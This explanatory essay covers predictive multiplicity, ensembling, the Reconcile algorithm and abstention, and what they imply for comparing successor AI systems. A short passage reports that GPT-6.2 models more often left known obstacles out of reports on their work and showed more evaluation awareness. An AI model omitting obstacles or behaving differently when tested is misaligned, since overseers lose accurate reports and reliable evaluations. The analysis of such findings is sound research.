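# Reducing predictive multiplicity by ensembling, reconciliation and abstention, and what this can do for the values of successor AI systems

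## Why do equally good models disagree, and why does it matter when one AI system replaces another?

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models for the same task are about equally accurate overall but give conflicting predictions for the same individual case. It occurs wherever people fit models to data, from credit scoring and medical risk assessment to large neural networks. A developer normally deploys only one of these models, so the prediction a person gets can depend on an arbitrary choice between them. A related problem arises when a developer replaces one AI system (the predecessor) with a later one (the successor). The two may score similarly on standard tests but differ in their value-relevant behaviour, meaning behaviour that shows what a system favours or refuses, such as its honesty or its choices between conflicting goals.

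Suppose a bank has two credit models that sort the same 1,000 applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and each classifies 800 of them correctly. If the two models make their 200 mistakes on the same people, they agree about everyone. If they make them on different people, they disagree about 400 applicants, because with only two possible answers, exactly one model is wrong in every disagreement. If the mistakes fall independently, the expected number of disagreements is 320. Both models are 80% accurate in all three cases. Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity* that the bank may refuse a disputed applicant a loan that an equally good model would have approved.

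### From Rashomon to a count of conflicting predictions

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave this phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and give very different accounts of it in court. One of Breiman's examples is a regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman saw the same effect in decision trees and neural networks. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct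 solutions of about equal accuracy.

Breiman worried mainly about explanation. When many models fit equally well, statisticians cannot determine which one generated the data, as Rudin (2025) puts it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. This need not affect any applicant, since two models can rely on different variables and still give everyone the same answer. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied cases where the models' answers conflict and worked out how to count those cases.

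Their method starts from a baseline, the most accurate model of a given type, and a margin of extra error that the developer would tolerate. Every model of that type whose error is within the margin belongs to what researchers now usually call the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues defined two measures over this set:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose prediction would change if the developer swapped the baseline for one other model in the set.
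- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline.

Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy, because competing models may differ from the baseline on different people. Marx and colleagues give a toy problem with 100 cases and four simple models, each wrong on 25 of them. Any two models differ on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. But every case gets a conflicting prediction from at least one model, so ambiguity is 100%.

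On real data the numbers are smaller but still large. Marx and colleagues used data on 5,380 people from the COMPAS records, which journalists at ProPublica used in 2016 to study software that predicts reoffending. The best linear model had an error of 32.7%. A competing model with an error at most one percentage point higher changed the prediction for 17% of the people, and 44% received a different prediction from at least one model in the Rashomon set. Across eight such datasets, this ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the same margin. It also differed by race in a dataset about violent reoffending, where 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

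More accurate models have less room to disagree, at least on the distribution of cases where their accuracy was measured. Marx and colleagues proved that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error plus the margin. As in the credit example, whenever two models conflict on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the conflicts cannot outnumber the two models' combined mistakes. Two models that are 80% accurate can therefore disagree on at most 40% of cases, and two that are 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2%.

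These counts are exact, but only for linear models, where an optimisation program can search the whole Rashomon set. It is more common to train many models and compare them, which misses equally good models that nobody trained. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 models fitted to the COMPAS data with one standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Low disagreement among a handful of trained models is therefore weak evidence that the full set agrees.

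Yes-or-no answers are also a crude measure of disagreement when models output probabilities. Hsu and Calmon note that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off even though they are practically the same forecast. Yes-or-no answers can also hide large differences. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) constructed two models with almost equal performance and identical yes-or-no answers. One gave a certain case a risk of 9.3%, and the other gave it 40.0%. A lender who prices loans by risk would treat a borrower with those two scores very differently depending on the model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore let the user choose how big a gap counts as a conflict, and then compute ambiguity and discrepancy as before.

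### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement comes from chance in training. A training run is one execution of a training recipe (the data, the model design and the procedure for fitting the model to the data), and most recipes include random steps. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, typically fixes a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data. Both affect the final model. Small changes to the data can also affect it, as Breiman showed with decision trees.

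Models also disagree because of developers' decisions. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and traced conflicting models to choices about how to filter the data, which type of model to use, how to set its training parameters and how to select the final model. Developers make some of these choices deliberately and others out of habit. The choice of random seed is an extreme case, since nobody can know its effect until the training run is over.

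A more basic cause is that the data do not determine a single answer. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing information. First, the recorded features may not determine the outcome, so two applicants with identical files can behave differently. Second, the developer has only a finite sample, which is consistent with many patterns. More or better data can reduce the second problem but not the first. In experiments with synthetic data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that models disagreed more where the two classes overlapped, on unusual cases close to the boundary between them, and on minority groups.

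The random seed has a larger effect on behaviour that the usual accuracy test does not measure. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, summarises an experiment by 40 researchers on image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language models and clinical risk predictors. They trained several copies of each model, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test. Then they gave the copies "stress tests", such as pixelated images or a swap in the gender of pronouns. The copies varied substantially more on these than on the ordinary test, sometimes by an order of magnitude. The seed affected how sensitive a medical model was to the type of camera, for example. The systems were small by today's standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current language models. But the mechanism is more general, because selecting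 models on one measure restricts the Rashomon set only along that measure, and two models can still differ a great deal in whatever it leaves out.

### Variation between runs and error that all runs share

Disagreement between models reveals only part of their error. Statisticians split error into variance and bias. Variance, or run-to-run variation, is the part of a model's behaviour that changes when the same training procedure is repeated. Bias, or shared error, is a mistake that all or most runs make.

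For probability forecasts, the split is exact if one scores them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take all applicants with the same file, and let p be the true share of them who default. Let m be the average forecast over many runs of the recipe, and v the variance of the forecasts around m. Then

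expected Brier score of a single run = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v.

The first term is chance in the world, which no model with this information can remove. The second is shared error and the third is run-to-run variation. Suppose that half of these applicants default, and that half of the runs forecast 20% and the other half 40%. The average forecast is 30%. Chance contributes 0.25, shared error 0.04 and run-to-run variation 0.01, for a total of 0.30. Someone who compares the runs can see only the last 0.01, and can't tell that every forecast is too low, by 20 percentage points on average. If every run had forecast 30%, the disagreement would be zero but the shared error would still be 0.04.

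Which errors count as shared depends on which models one compares. If every run of one training recipe makes the same error, a recipe that uses different data may not, and comparing the two can then expose the error. The error may well persist if both recipes use the same flawed data.

Researchers have three main responses to predictive multiplicity, and each assumes something about the nature of the disagreement. Ensembling averages the outputs of several models or puts them to a vote, and assumes the disagreement is mostly noise. Reconciliation uses observed outcomes to correct two models where they disagree, until they nearly agree, and assumes the disagreement is an error that evidence can correct. Abstention gives no answer, or passes the case to someone else, when the models do not agree enough, and treats the disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

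The assumptions can fail. D'Amour compares averaging to a study in which several contradictory causal models fit the data equally well and their average is rarely the right answer. Marx and colleagues, who recommend no general cure, want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test error and to give the people affected a say in what to do about it.

### When a successor replaces a predecessor

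Discrepancy measures the largest number of answers that could change if a developer replaced the model in use with an equally good one. Engineers use the word "churn" for the changes that actually occur when a model is updated. But Marx and colleagues held the data and the type of model fixed, whereas developers usually change the training recipe between generations of an AI system, which makes any difference harder to interpret.

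Two released models may differ because their training recipes produce different behaviour on average, or because one run of either recipe landed some way from that recipe's average. With one model from each recipe, nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each source contributes. Suppose that models from a certain recipe leave important facts out of 10% of their reports on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs. If a developer runs that recipe twice, the gap between the two models will have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Testing the models on more tasks would measure their rates more precisely but would not shrink this gap. Only more training runs would show how large a gap to expect from chance, and Ganesh and colleagues note that training several models is expensive, particularly when the models are large.

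In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it more reliably did what its developers and users want. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The training method had clearly changed, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment improvements from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading of the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the alignment tests, including whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work.

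Two successors followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its main findings a few days later in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He reports that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

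That could be an effect of the new recipe or of chance differences between training runs, and the published comparison does not show which. Both new models moved in the same direction, which would suggest that the recipe was responsible if their training runs were independent. But the two may share much of their training, and OpenAI compared both with the same single predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If Astra happened to mention obstacles more often than other runs of its recipe would have, almost any successor would look worse by comparison.

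The similar scores on the other tests are also ambiguous. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested). A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, so similar scores could hide a change in ordinary use.

The remedy depends on what causes the omissions. If they come from chance in one training run, OpenAI could train again with another seed, or combine several runs, and expect some improvement. If they come from the recipe, every new run will tend to show them, and averaging over runs will keep them. To find out which, the company would have to train each recipe several times and give all the resulting models the same tests. This would be very expensive for the largest systems, but researchers have begun to measure how much value-relevant behaviour varies from run to run in smaller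 models.

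## How much disagreement does combining many models remove?

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to run the same training procedure several times with different random seeds, then average the models' probabilities or take a majority vote. Developers build ensembles from many kinds of model, including reward models, which score another model's outputs.

Repeating the whole procedure with new seeds would produce a different ensemble. The important measure for an applicant or a patient is how often two ensembles built the same way would give different answers.

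### Averaging and voting

Averaging works because independent random deviations partly cancel. If the forecasts of single runs have variance v, the average of k independent runs has variance v/k, and its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v/k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. In the earlier loan example, where half of the runs forecast 20% and the other half 40%, averaging ten runs lowers the expected score from 0.30 to 0.291. Averaging more runs cannot bring it below 0.29, because averaging does not reduce the error that the runs share.

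The disagreement shrinks quickly as more runs are averaged. The typical gap (the root mean square) is 14 percentage points between two single runs, 4.5 points between two ten-run averages, and 1.4 points between two hundred-run averages. In this example, averaging removes nearly all the visible disagreement but only about 3% of the error.

Votes behave differently, because a yes-or-no answer cannot change gradually. If each run outputs yes with probability 0.6, two single runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority of 11 runs is yes about 75% of the time, so two majorities still disagree about 37% of the time. With 101 runs, the majority is yes about 98% of the time, and disagreement falls to about 4%. The table shows how much the reduction in disagreement depends on how evenly the runs split.

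| Share of runs that output yes | Two single runs disagree | Two 11-run majorities disagree | Two 101-run majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 60% | 48% | 37% | 4% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.06% | practically never |

A small ensemble is enough when runs clearly favor one answer, but it removes almost no disagreement when they split nearly evenly. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split. If 60% of runs favor one answer, ensembles of 101 runs disagree with each other 4% of the time. If only 51% do, reaching the same rate takes roughly 10,000 runs per ensemble.

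Voting settles on the recipe's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. This usually raises overall accuracy, since most runs of a good recipe are right about most cases. But where most runs are wrong, voting makes an error more likely. If the correct answer in the 60% case is no, a single run is wrong 60% of the time, an 11-run majority 75% of the time and a 101-run majority 98% of the time.

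Voting and averaging can also give different answers from the same models. If three models put an applicant's chance of repayment at 45%, 45% and 90%, the vote is two to one against the applicant, but the average of 60% is in favour. Averaging uses each model's confidence, so one overconfident model can sway the result more than it could in a vote, where all models count equally.

### Why fairness researchers turned to ensembles

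Some of the theory came out of research on fairness interventions, which adjust a model so that, for example, its error rates are similar for different racial groups. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed that such an intervention can increase multiplicity, even though it rules out some models.

Their simplest example is a classifier with one feature and one cut-off. Without a fairness constraint, a single cut-off minimises the error, but it leaves an average gap of 0.15 between two groups' error rates. The constraint limits that gap to 0.10. Two other cut-offs tie for the lowest error within that limit, so there are now two best models instead of one, and they classify people near the boundary differently.

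In one experiment on predicting students' performance, Long and colleagues trained ten random forests (models that combine many decision trees) with different seeds, and the ten mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. The usual measures of accuracy and fairness did not reveal this disagreement. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, interventions cut the fairness gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. At least one method avoided this side effect and produced models that agreed on 90% of cases.

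Averaging the constrained models into ensembles removed the multiplicity that the intervention had added, but not what was there before. The researchers measured how much the scores varied across ten such ensembles. The variation fell to the level of the original random forests with 30 models in each ensemble on the Brazilian data, and with 17 on data about US high-school students. The ensembles also stayed fair in these tests, although there is no proof that they always will.

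Long and colleagues also proved a general bound. If two ensembles each average m independently trained models with equal weights, the probability that their scores for a given case differ by at least ν is at most 4·exp(−ν²m/2). The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, but it is conservative because it covers scores that vary as widely as possible. Under this bound, guaranteeing less than a 5% chance of a gap of ten points or more (ν = 0.1) takes 877 models per ensemble. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, eight models per ensemble are enough.

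For yes-or-no answers, the guarantee also requires that few averaged scores lie within some band around 50%. For a group of people, it has no force unless the expected number of them inside the band is below 0.5. The developer can choose a narrower band, but halving its width takes four times as many models.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) suggests that some unfairness comes from run-to-run variation. Cooper and colleagues combined models trained on different samples of the data. This improved consistency, accuracy and fairness metrics without any fairness intervention, and it nearly eliminated the measured differences between groups in almost all their tasks. If this holds more widely, developers should reduce the variance before measuring how much unfairness is left to correct.

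### Ensembles of a fixed size still disagree

Few developers can afford hundreds of models, so close cases remain a practical problem. For example, an applicant's score might average 52% over all possible runs, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points and a cut-off of 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, two single runs fall on opposite sides of the cut-off 49% of the time. Two averages of ten runs each do so 39% of the time, and two averages of 100 runs each do so 4% of the time.

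Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, try to identify such cases in advance. They take the distance between the averaged score and 50%, which they call the ensemble margin, and subtract a penalty for instability, which is the average change in the models' outputs under small random changes to the input. Cases with a low result go to a human reviewer.

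To test this, they fine-tuned language models with different seeds and kept 100 for each task, all with an error within three percentage points of the best. From this pool they drew ensembles of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models, 500 times for each size. In one task, BERT (a small language model from 2018) had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong answers were not sent for review. Three models reduced this to about 25%, and the full pool of 100 to about 15%. The results largely levelled off at around ten models. But larger ensembles also sent more correct answers to the reviewers.

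The experiment probably understates how much large ensembles differ from one another, because two random draws of 30 models from the same 100 share nine models on average, whereas two developers working independently would share none. The accompanying theorem covers only stable cases, where every model in the Rashomon set is already close to the average, and gives no guarantee for contested ones. For a stable case, the probability that a finite ensemble will identify it as stable rises exponentially with the number of models.

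A measure of consistency also cannot detect errors that the models share, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, which is why some wrong answers got through even with the full pool.

### What the error curve reveals about disagreement

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound the disagreement between two ensembles using only accuracy, so a developer who has built one may not need to build a second to check whether they agree. The paper defines the disagreement D between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions. For two independent runs of the same recipe, the expected value of D is twice the run-to-run variance.

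Let MSE₁ and MSE₂ be the mean squared errors of the two models, which for forecasts of a yes-or-no event are their Brier scores. Let MSE_avg be the error of a third model that outputs the average of their predictions. Then

D = 2(MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2·MSE_avg).

The proof needs only school algebra. For a single case, let a and b be the two models' errors, meaning prediction minus outcome. The outcome cancels when one subtracts one prediction from the other, so the predictions differ by a − b. The averaged model has an error of (a + b)/2. For any two numbers,

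(a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2a² + 2b².

The term (a + b)² is four times the squared error of the averaged model. Moving it to the right-hand side and averaging over all cases gives the identity. As a check, suppose an event happens after one model gave it a 50% chance and the other 90%. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, and the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The formula gives 2(0.25 + 0.01 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is the square of the 40-point gap.

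Averaging two models gives an error lower than their mean error by a quarter of their disagreement. Researchers have known a more general version of this since the 1990s and normally use it to explain why ensembles work. Eaton and colleagues instead use it to show that two models can't disagree much. If the models disagree a lot, their average must be much more accurate than they are on average. So if no combination of the two could be much more accurate, they cannot disagree much. The argument doesn't require anyone to build the averaged model.

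They first apply this to stacking, a form of ensembling that uses regression to weight the models instead of weighting them equally. Suppose two developers each train k models independently with the same recipe and stack them. Let R_k be the expected error of a stack of k models, and R_2k that of a stack of 2k models.

1. Pool the two developers' models and stack all 2k of them. The expected error is R_2k.
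2. The average of the two original stacks is one possible weighting of the pooled models. The regression picks the best weighting, so the pooled stack is at least as accurate as that average.
3. Put the pooled stack's error in place of MSE_avg in the identity. Since it is no larger, the right-hand side can only grow, and it becomes an upper limit on D.
4. In expectation, MSE₁ and MSE₂ both equal R_k. The expected disagreement is therefore at most 2(R_k + R_k − 2R_2k), or 4(R_k − R_2k).

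The disagreement between two stacks is thus limited by how much doubling the number of models would still improve accuracy. If ten models have an expected error of 0.200 and twenty have 0.195, the disagreement between two ten-model stacks is at most 0.02, which allows a typical gap of 14 percentage points. If twenty models have 0.199, the typical gap is at most about 6 points, and at 0.1999 it is at most 2 points. Individual forecasts can therefore still differ quite a lot when the error curve looks almost flat. A better proof cannot lower the limit in general, because Eaton and colleagues constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

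They advise doubling the number of models until the error on fresh data stops falling. In theory this could take a very long time. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by 0.1 at most ten times, so there must be some ensemble of at most 1,024 models for which doubling lowers the error by no more than 0.1. But a drop of 0.1 still permits a disagreement of 0.4, which is almost no restriction. The method depends on real error curves flattening much sooner, as they usually do. It also assumes that the regression has enough data to find the best weights.

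A flat curve does not show that the models are accurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a recipe that very rarely produces a perfect model and otherwise produces models whose outputs are unrelated to the outcome. If one run in 10,000 is perfect, a stack of ten models has a 0.1% chance of containing a perfect one. Without a perfect model, the regression gives every model a weight of about zero, so two such stacks make practically the same worthless prediction. Doubling from ten to twenty models hardly changes the error, and a developer who followed the advice would stop adding models.

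Adding more models would at first reduce agreement. At about 7,000 models, each stack has an even chance of containing a perfect one, so half the time one developer's stack has one and the other's does not. The stacks agree again only at several tens of thousands of models, when nearly every stack contains a perfect one, and this time they agree on the right answers. The example is extreme, but it shows that disagreement can rise while a method improves.

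The same argument applies to some single models. Two neural networks can be combined into one network of twice the size that outputs their average. If training comes close to finding the best network of each size, the disagreement between two networks of the same size is therefore limited by how much doubling the size would reduce the error. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why independently trained large language models agree so often. It is less certain how fast the disagreement falls as networks grow. If the error declines with size n in proportion to n^(−γ), so does the limit on disagreement, and they put γ between about 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the limit takes a network four times as large if γ is 0.5, and about a million times as large if γ is 0.05. The result applies only to models trained for the same task on data from the same source, and a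 predecessor and its successor often differ in task or data source.

### A test on medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 classifiers on medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Almost none of the differences in accuracy within a group of 50 were statistically significant, but the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

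The researchers then formed ensembles of two, five and ten models. An ensemble gives a diagnosis only if all its members agree, and otherwise passes the case to a human expert. The table shows the results for one of the designs, EfficientNetB2. The ensemble results cover only cases that the first ensemble answered.

| Images | Two single models give the same answer | Two ten-model ensembles give the same answer |
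|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Retinal scans | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Breast ultrasound | 89.4% | 87.0% |

Ensembles removed roughly 40% of the instability on three of the five datasets. The blood cell dataset had little instability to begin with, and on the breast ultrasound dataset, which had only 156 test images, instability increased. Lockfisch and colleagues call the ensemble figures conservative because a case does not count as stable if the second ensemble abstains on it.

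If an ensemble gives a diagnosis only when all its models agree and otherwise sends the patient to a doctor, most of the remaining instability is probably in whether the patient gets an automatic diagnosis. Suppose 60% of runs favour one of two diagnoses. Two ten-model ensembles would give opposite diagnoses about once in a million tries, but each would give a diagnosis only 0.6% of the time. If 95% of runs agree, a ten-model ensemble is unanimous about 60% of the time, so about 48% of the time one ensemble gives a diagnosis while another sends the same patient to a doctor. A less strict rule, such as a statistical test on the votes, would leave fewer cases unanswered.

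Ensembles were also more often correct on the cases they did answer. On the chest X-rays, ensembles agreed with one another more than single models did, but they still consistently got some images wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute these errors to biases that all the models share.

Their figures give a rough estimate of how much error the models shared. Even the best of the 50 EfficientNetB2 models was wrong on 16.4% of the X-ray test cases, but two such models disagreed on only 2.7%. Since two models disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, a typical pair must have been wrong together on about 15% of cases, which is nearly all of their error. On the breast ultrasounds, models of the same design were wrong on 11.5% of cases on average and two models disagreed on 10.6%, so they were wrong together on only about 6%. Voting can therefore correct much more of the error on the ultrasounds.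 On the X-rays it can correct little, and the high agreement could give a hospital false confidence.

Changing the network design revealed some of these shared errors. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small version of EfficientNet with a larger one, the larger models disagreed on some images that every small model had misclassified, so an ensemble could now flag them. For other images that the small models had reliably classified correctly, the result now depended on the seed. On the X-rays, average accuracy barely changed (83.0% before and 82.8% after), but about 5% of the cases switched between unanimous and divided predictions. An ensemble of the small models could not have shown in advance which cases would switch.

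## Can evidence make two conflicting forecasts agree?

A simple average or a majority vote settles a disagreement between models without checking which one was right. If one model puts a patient's risk of a disease at 70% and another puts it at 40%, the average is 55%, even if medical records show that only 45% of such patients fell ill. Reconciliation uses records like these to correct the models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) presents an algorithm called Reconcile and proves that it makes any two models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

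Nobody can directly check a forecast for a single patient. The patient will either fall ill or stay healthy, and both results are compatible with a risk of 40% or 70%. Doctors can measure frequencies only in groups, and every patient belongs to many groups. Alice may be 65, have high blood pressure and work as a teacher, and the disease may be more common in one of these groups than in another. There is no obvious reason to prefer one group over the others, and the group of people who match Alice in every respect is too small to measure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

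Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by using the two models' disagreement to define the group. They take everyone to whom the first model gives a much higher risk than the second. The models' average forecasts for this group must also differ, so at least one average is wrong. Comparing each average with the share of the group that actually fell ill shows by how much.

### How Reconcile works

The user first chooses two numbers. The margin ε (epsilon) is the largest gap between two forecasts that still counts as agreement. The fraction α (alpha) is the share of cases on which the user will accept a larger gap. The user also needs cases with known outcomes that neither model saw in training, because a model can fit its training data so closely that its forecasts look right there and nowhere else. Reconcile then repeats five steps:

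1. Find all cases where the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if these make up less than α of all cases.
2. Split them into two groups by direction: cases where the first model is higher, and cases where the second is higher.
3. In each group, compute the average outcome and each model's average forecast.
4. For each model in each group, multiply the group's share of all cases by the squared gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. Pick the model and group with the largest result.
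5. Add the gap to all of that model's forecasts in that group, so that their average matches the average outcome. Return to step 1.

Suppose ε is 0.2, and the first model's forecast exceeds the second's by more than that for 10% of people. In this group, the models' forecasts average 0.70 and 0.40, and the observed rate is 0.45, so the first model is too high by 0.25 and the second is too low by 0.05. If neither model has a larger error in the other group, Reconcile subtracts 0.25 from each of the first model's forecasts for this group, so a forecast of 0.80 becomes 0.55.

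This correction lowers the first model's Brier score by 0.10 × 0.25² = 0.00625. In general, a shift of Δ lowers the score by the group's share times Δ². For a person with forecast f and outcome y, the shift changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², a reduction of 2Δ(y − f) − Δ². Reconcile set Δ to the average of y − f over the group, so the average reduction in the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ².

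After this round, the two models' forecasts average 0.45 and 0.40 in the group, but the models may still disagree about individuals. Someone whose forecasts were 0.90 and 0.30 now has 0.65 and 0.30, still a gap of more than 0.2. If people with gaps this large make up at least α of all cases, Reconcile runs another round on them. Otherwise it stops, and the second model's small error remains.

Reconcile can remove errors that averaging keeps. In the earlier loan example, averaging the runs that forecast 20% and 40% gives about 30%, although half of the applicants defaulted. With ε at 0.05, Reconcile would raise the 20% forecast to 50%. The two forecasts would still differ by ten points, which is more than ε, so Reconcile would then raise the 40% forecast to 50% too. But if both runs had forecast 30%, Reconcile would correct nothing because the runs would not disagree.

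Roth and colleagues adapted the correction step from research on multicalibration, which aims to make a model's forecasts correct on average in many groups listed beforehand. Reconcile forms its groups from the cases where the two forecasts disagree, so nobody needs to list them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let B₁ and B₂ be the two models' Brier scores at the start. Roth and colleagues proved that:

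- Reconcile stops after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds.
- Each round lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/16, so neither model ever gets worse.
- At the end, the forecasts differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases.

While Reconcile is still running, the disagreements cover at least α of all cases, so one of the two groups contains at least α/2. In that group, one model's forecasts all exceed the other's by more than ε, so its average forecast does too. The observed average must therefore differ from at least one model's average forecast by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², which is αε²/8. Reconcile also rounds each shift to a fixed grid, which reduces this gain by at most half. Since a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the number of corrections is limited.

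If α is 0.05, ε is 0.2 and both models start with a Brier score of 0.2, the limit is 3,200 rounds. This is a worst case, in which every round lowers the score by only 0.000125. The round in the worked example lowered the score by 50 times as much.

So far the guarantees cover only the cases used for the corrections. To extend them to new cases from the same source, Reconcile needs a number of observations on the order of

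log(1/δ) / (α³ε²),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and the formula leaves out some logarithmic factors. The disagreement on new cases is then at most 2α. The guarantee of lower error also carries over, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

The number of observations required does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much is recorded about each person. Roth and colleagues call it remarkably small, because measuring the average outcome in one group of size α to within ε already takes about log(1/δ)/(αε²) observations. Agreement on nearly everyone takes roughly 1/α² times as many, or 400 times if α is 0.05. But the constants are large, and with α at 0.05 and ε at 0.2, the full formula requires more than 50 million observations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the models disagree on at most 10% of new cases, though far smaller datasets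 have been enough in experiments.

### Agreement and truth

The theorem implies that when two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. This doesn't contradict the evidence for predictive multiplicity, because Marx and colleagues compared only linear models, and a model corrected by Reconcile need not be linear. A correction such as "subtract 0.25 wherever the first model exceeds the second by more than 0.2" can make a linear model nonlinear. Developers usually restrict the type of model to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Reconcile limits that risk by limiting the number of corrections.

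This freedom has practical drawbacks. The bank has to run both models to know whether a new applicant belongs to a corrected group. If a developer reconciled a successor with its predecessor in this way, the developer would have to keep running the predecessor for as long as the successor was in use, unless it trained another model to imitate the result. A bank that must use a simple scorecard, perhaps because a regulator requires one, can't adopt the corrected model.

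Reconcile also guarantees agreement but not accuracy. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Forecasters who know only the date cannot tell from any record of past rain which world they live in. If two forecasters both say 50% every day, Reconcile stops at once because they agree, even though in the second world they are off by 50 percentage points every day. They would have to change their minds only if a third forecaster made more accurate predictions on new days. Each correction reduces the error, but the corrections end once the forecasters agree, which may be long before they are right.

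The result resembles a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Roth and colleagues consider forecasters who share the evidence but may not share prior beliefs, and who come to agree because both accept corrections from the outcomes.

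Forecasters built from language models can disagree because they have read different things. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents independently research a question and each forecast a probability. A supervisor agent then identifies their disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them. This method gathers more information about one event before it happens, whereas Reconcile needs the outcomes of many past cases.

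### People on whom the models still disagree

Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, and a man called Kasey is among the other 1%. Kasey wants an unambiguous forecast, and the models' agreement about almost everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues, who adapted this objection from a question by Konstantin Genin, concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They reply that so few people are in his position that an institution can treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person. With more data, it could also shrink the group.

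The reply is reasonable if such people really are rare, but the theorem's guarantee of that requires a great deal of data. Agreement to within one point on about 99% of people requires on the order of ten billion observations, even before including constant factors, which is more than the number of people alive. The guarantee also covers only the population the data came from. If the sample contains too few people like Kasey, the models may disagree about many more of them in practice.

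The remaining disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. Roth and colleagues show that the reconciled models' average forecasts for any group can differ by at most ε + α/p, where p is the group's share of the population. With ε and α both at 1%, this limit is 3 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population but 51 points for one that makes up 2%, so the theorem gives the smaller group almost no protection.

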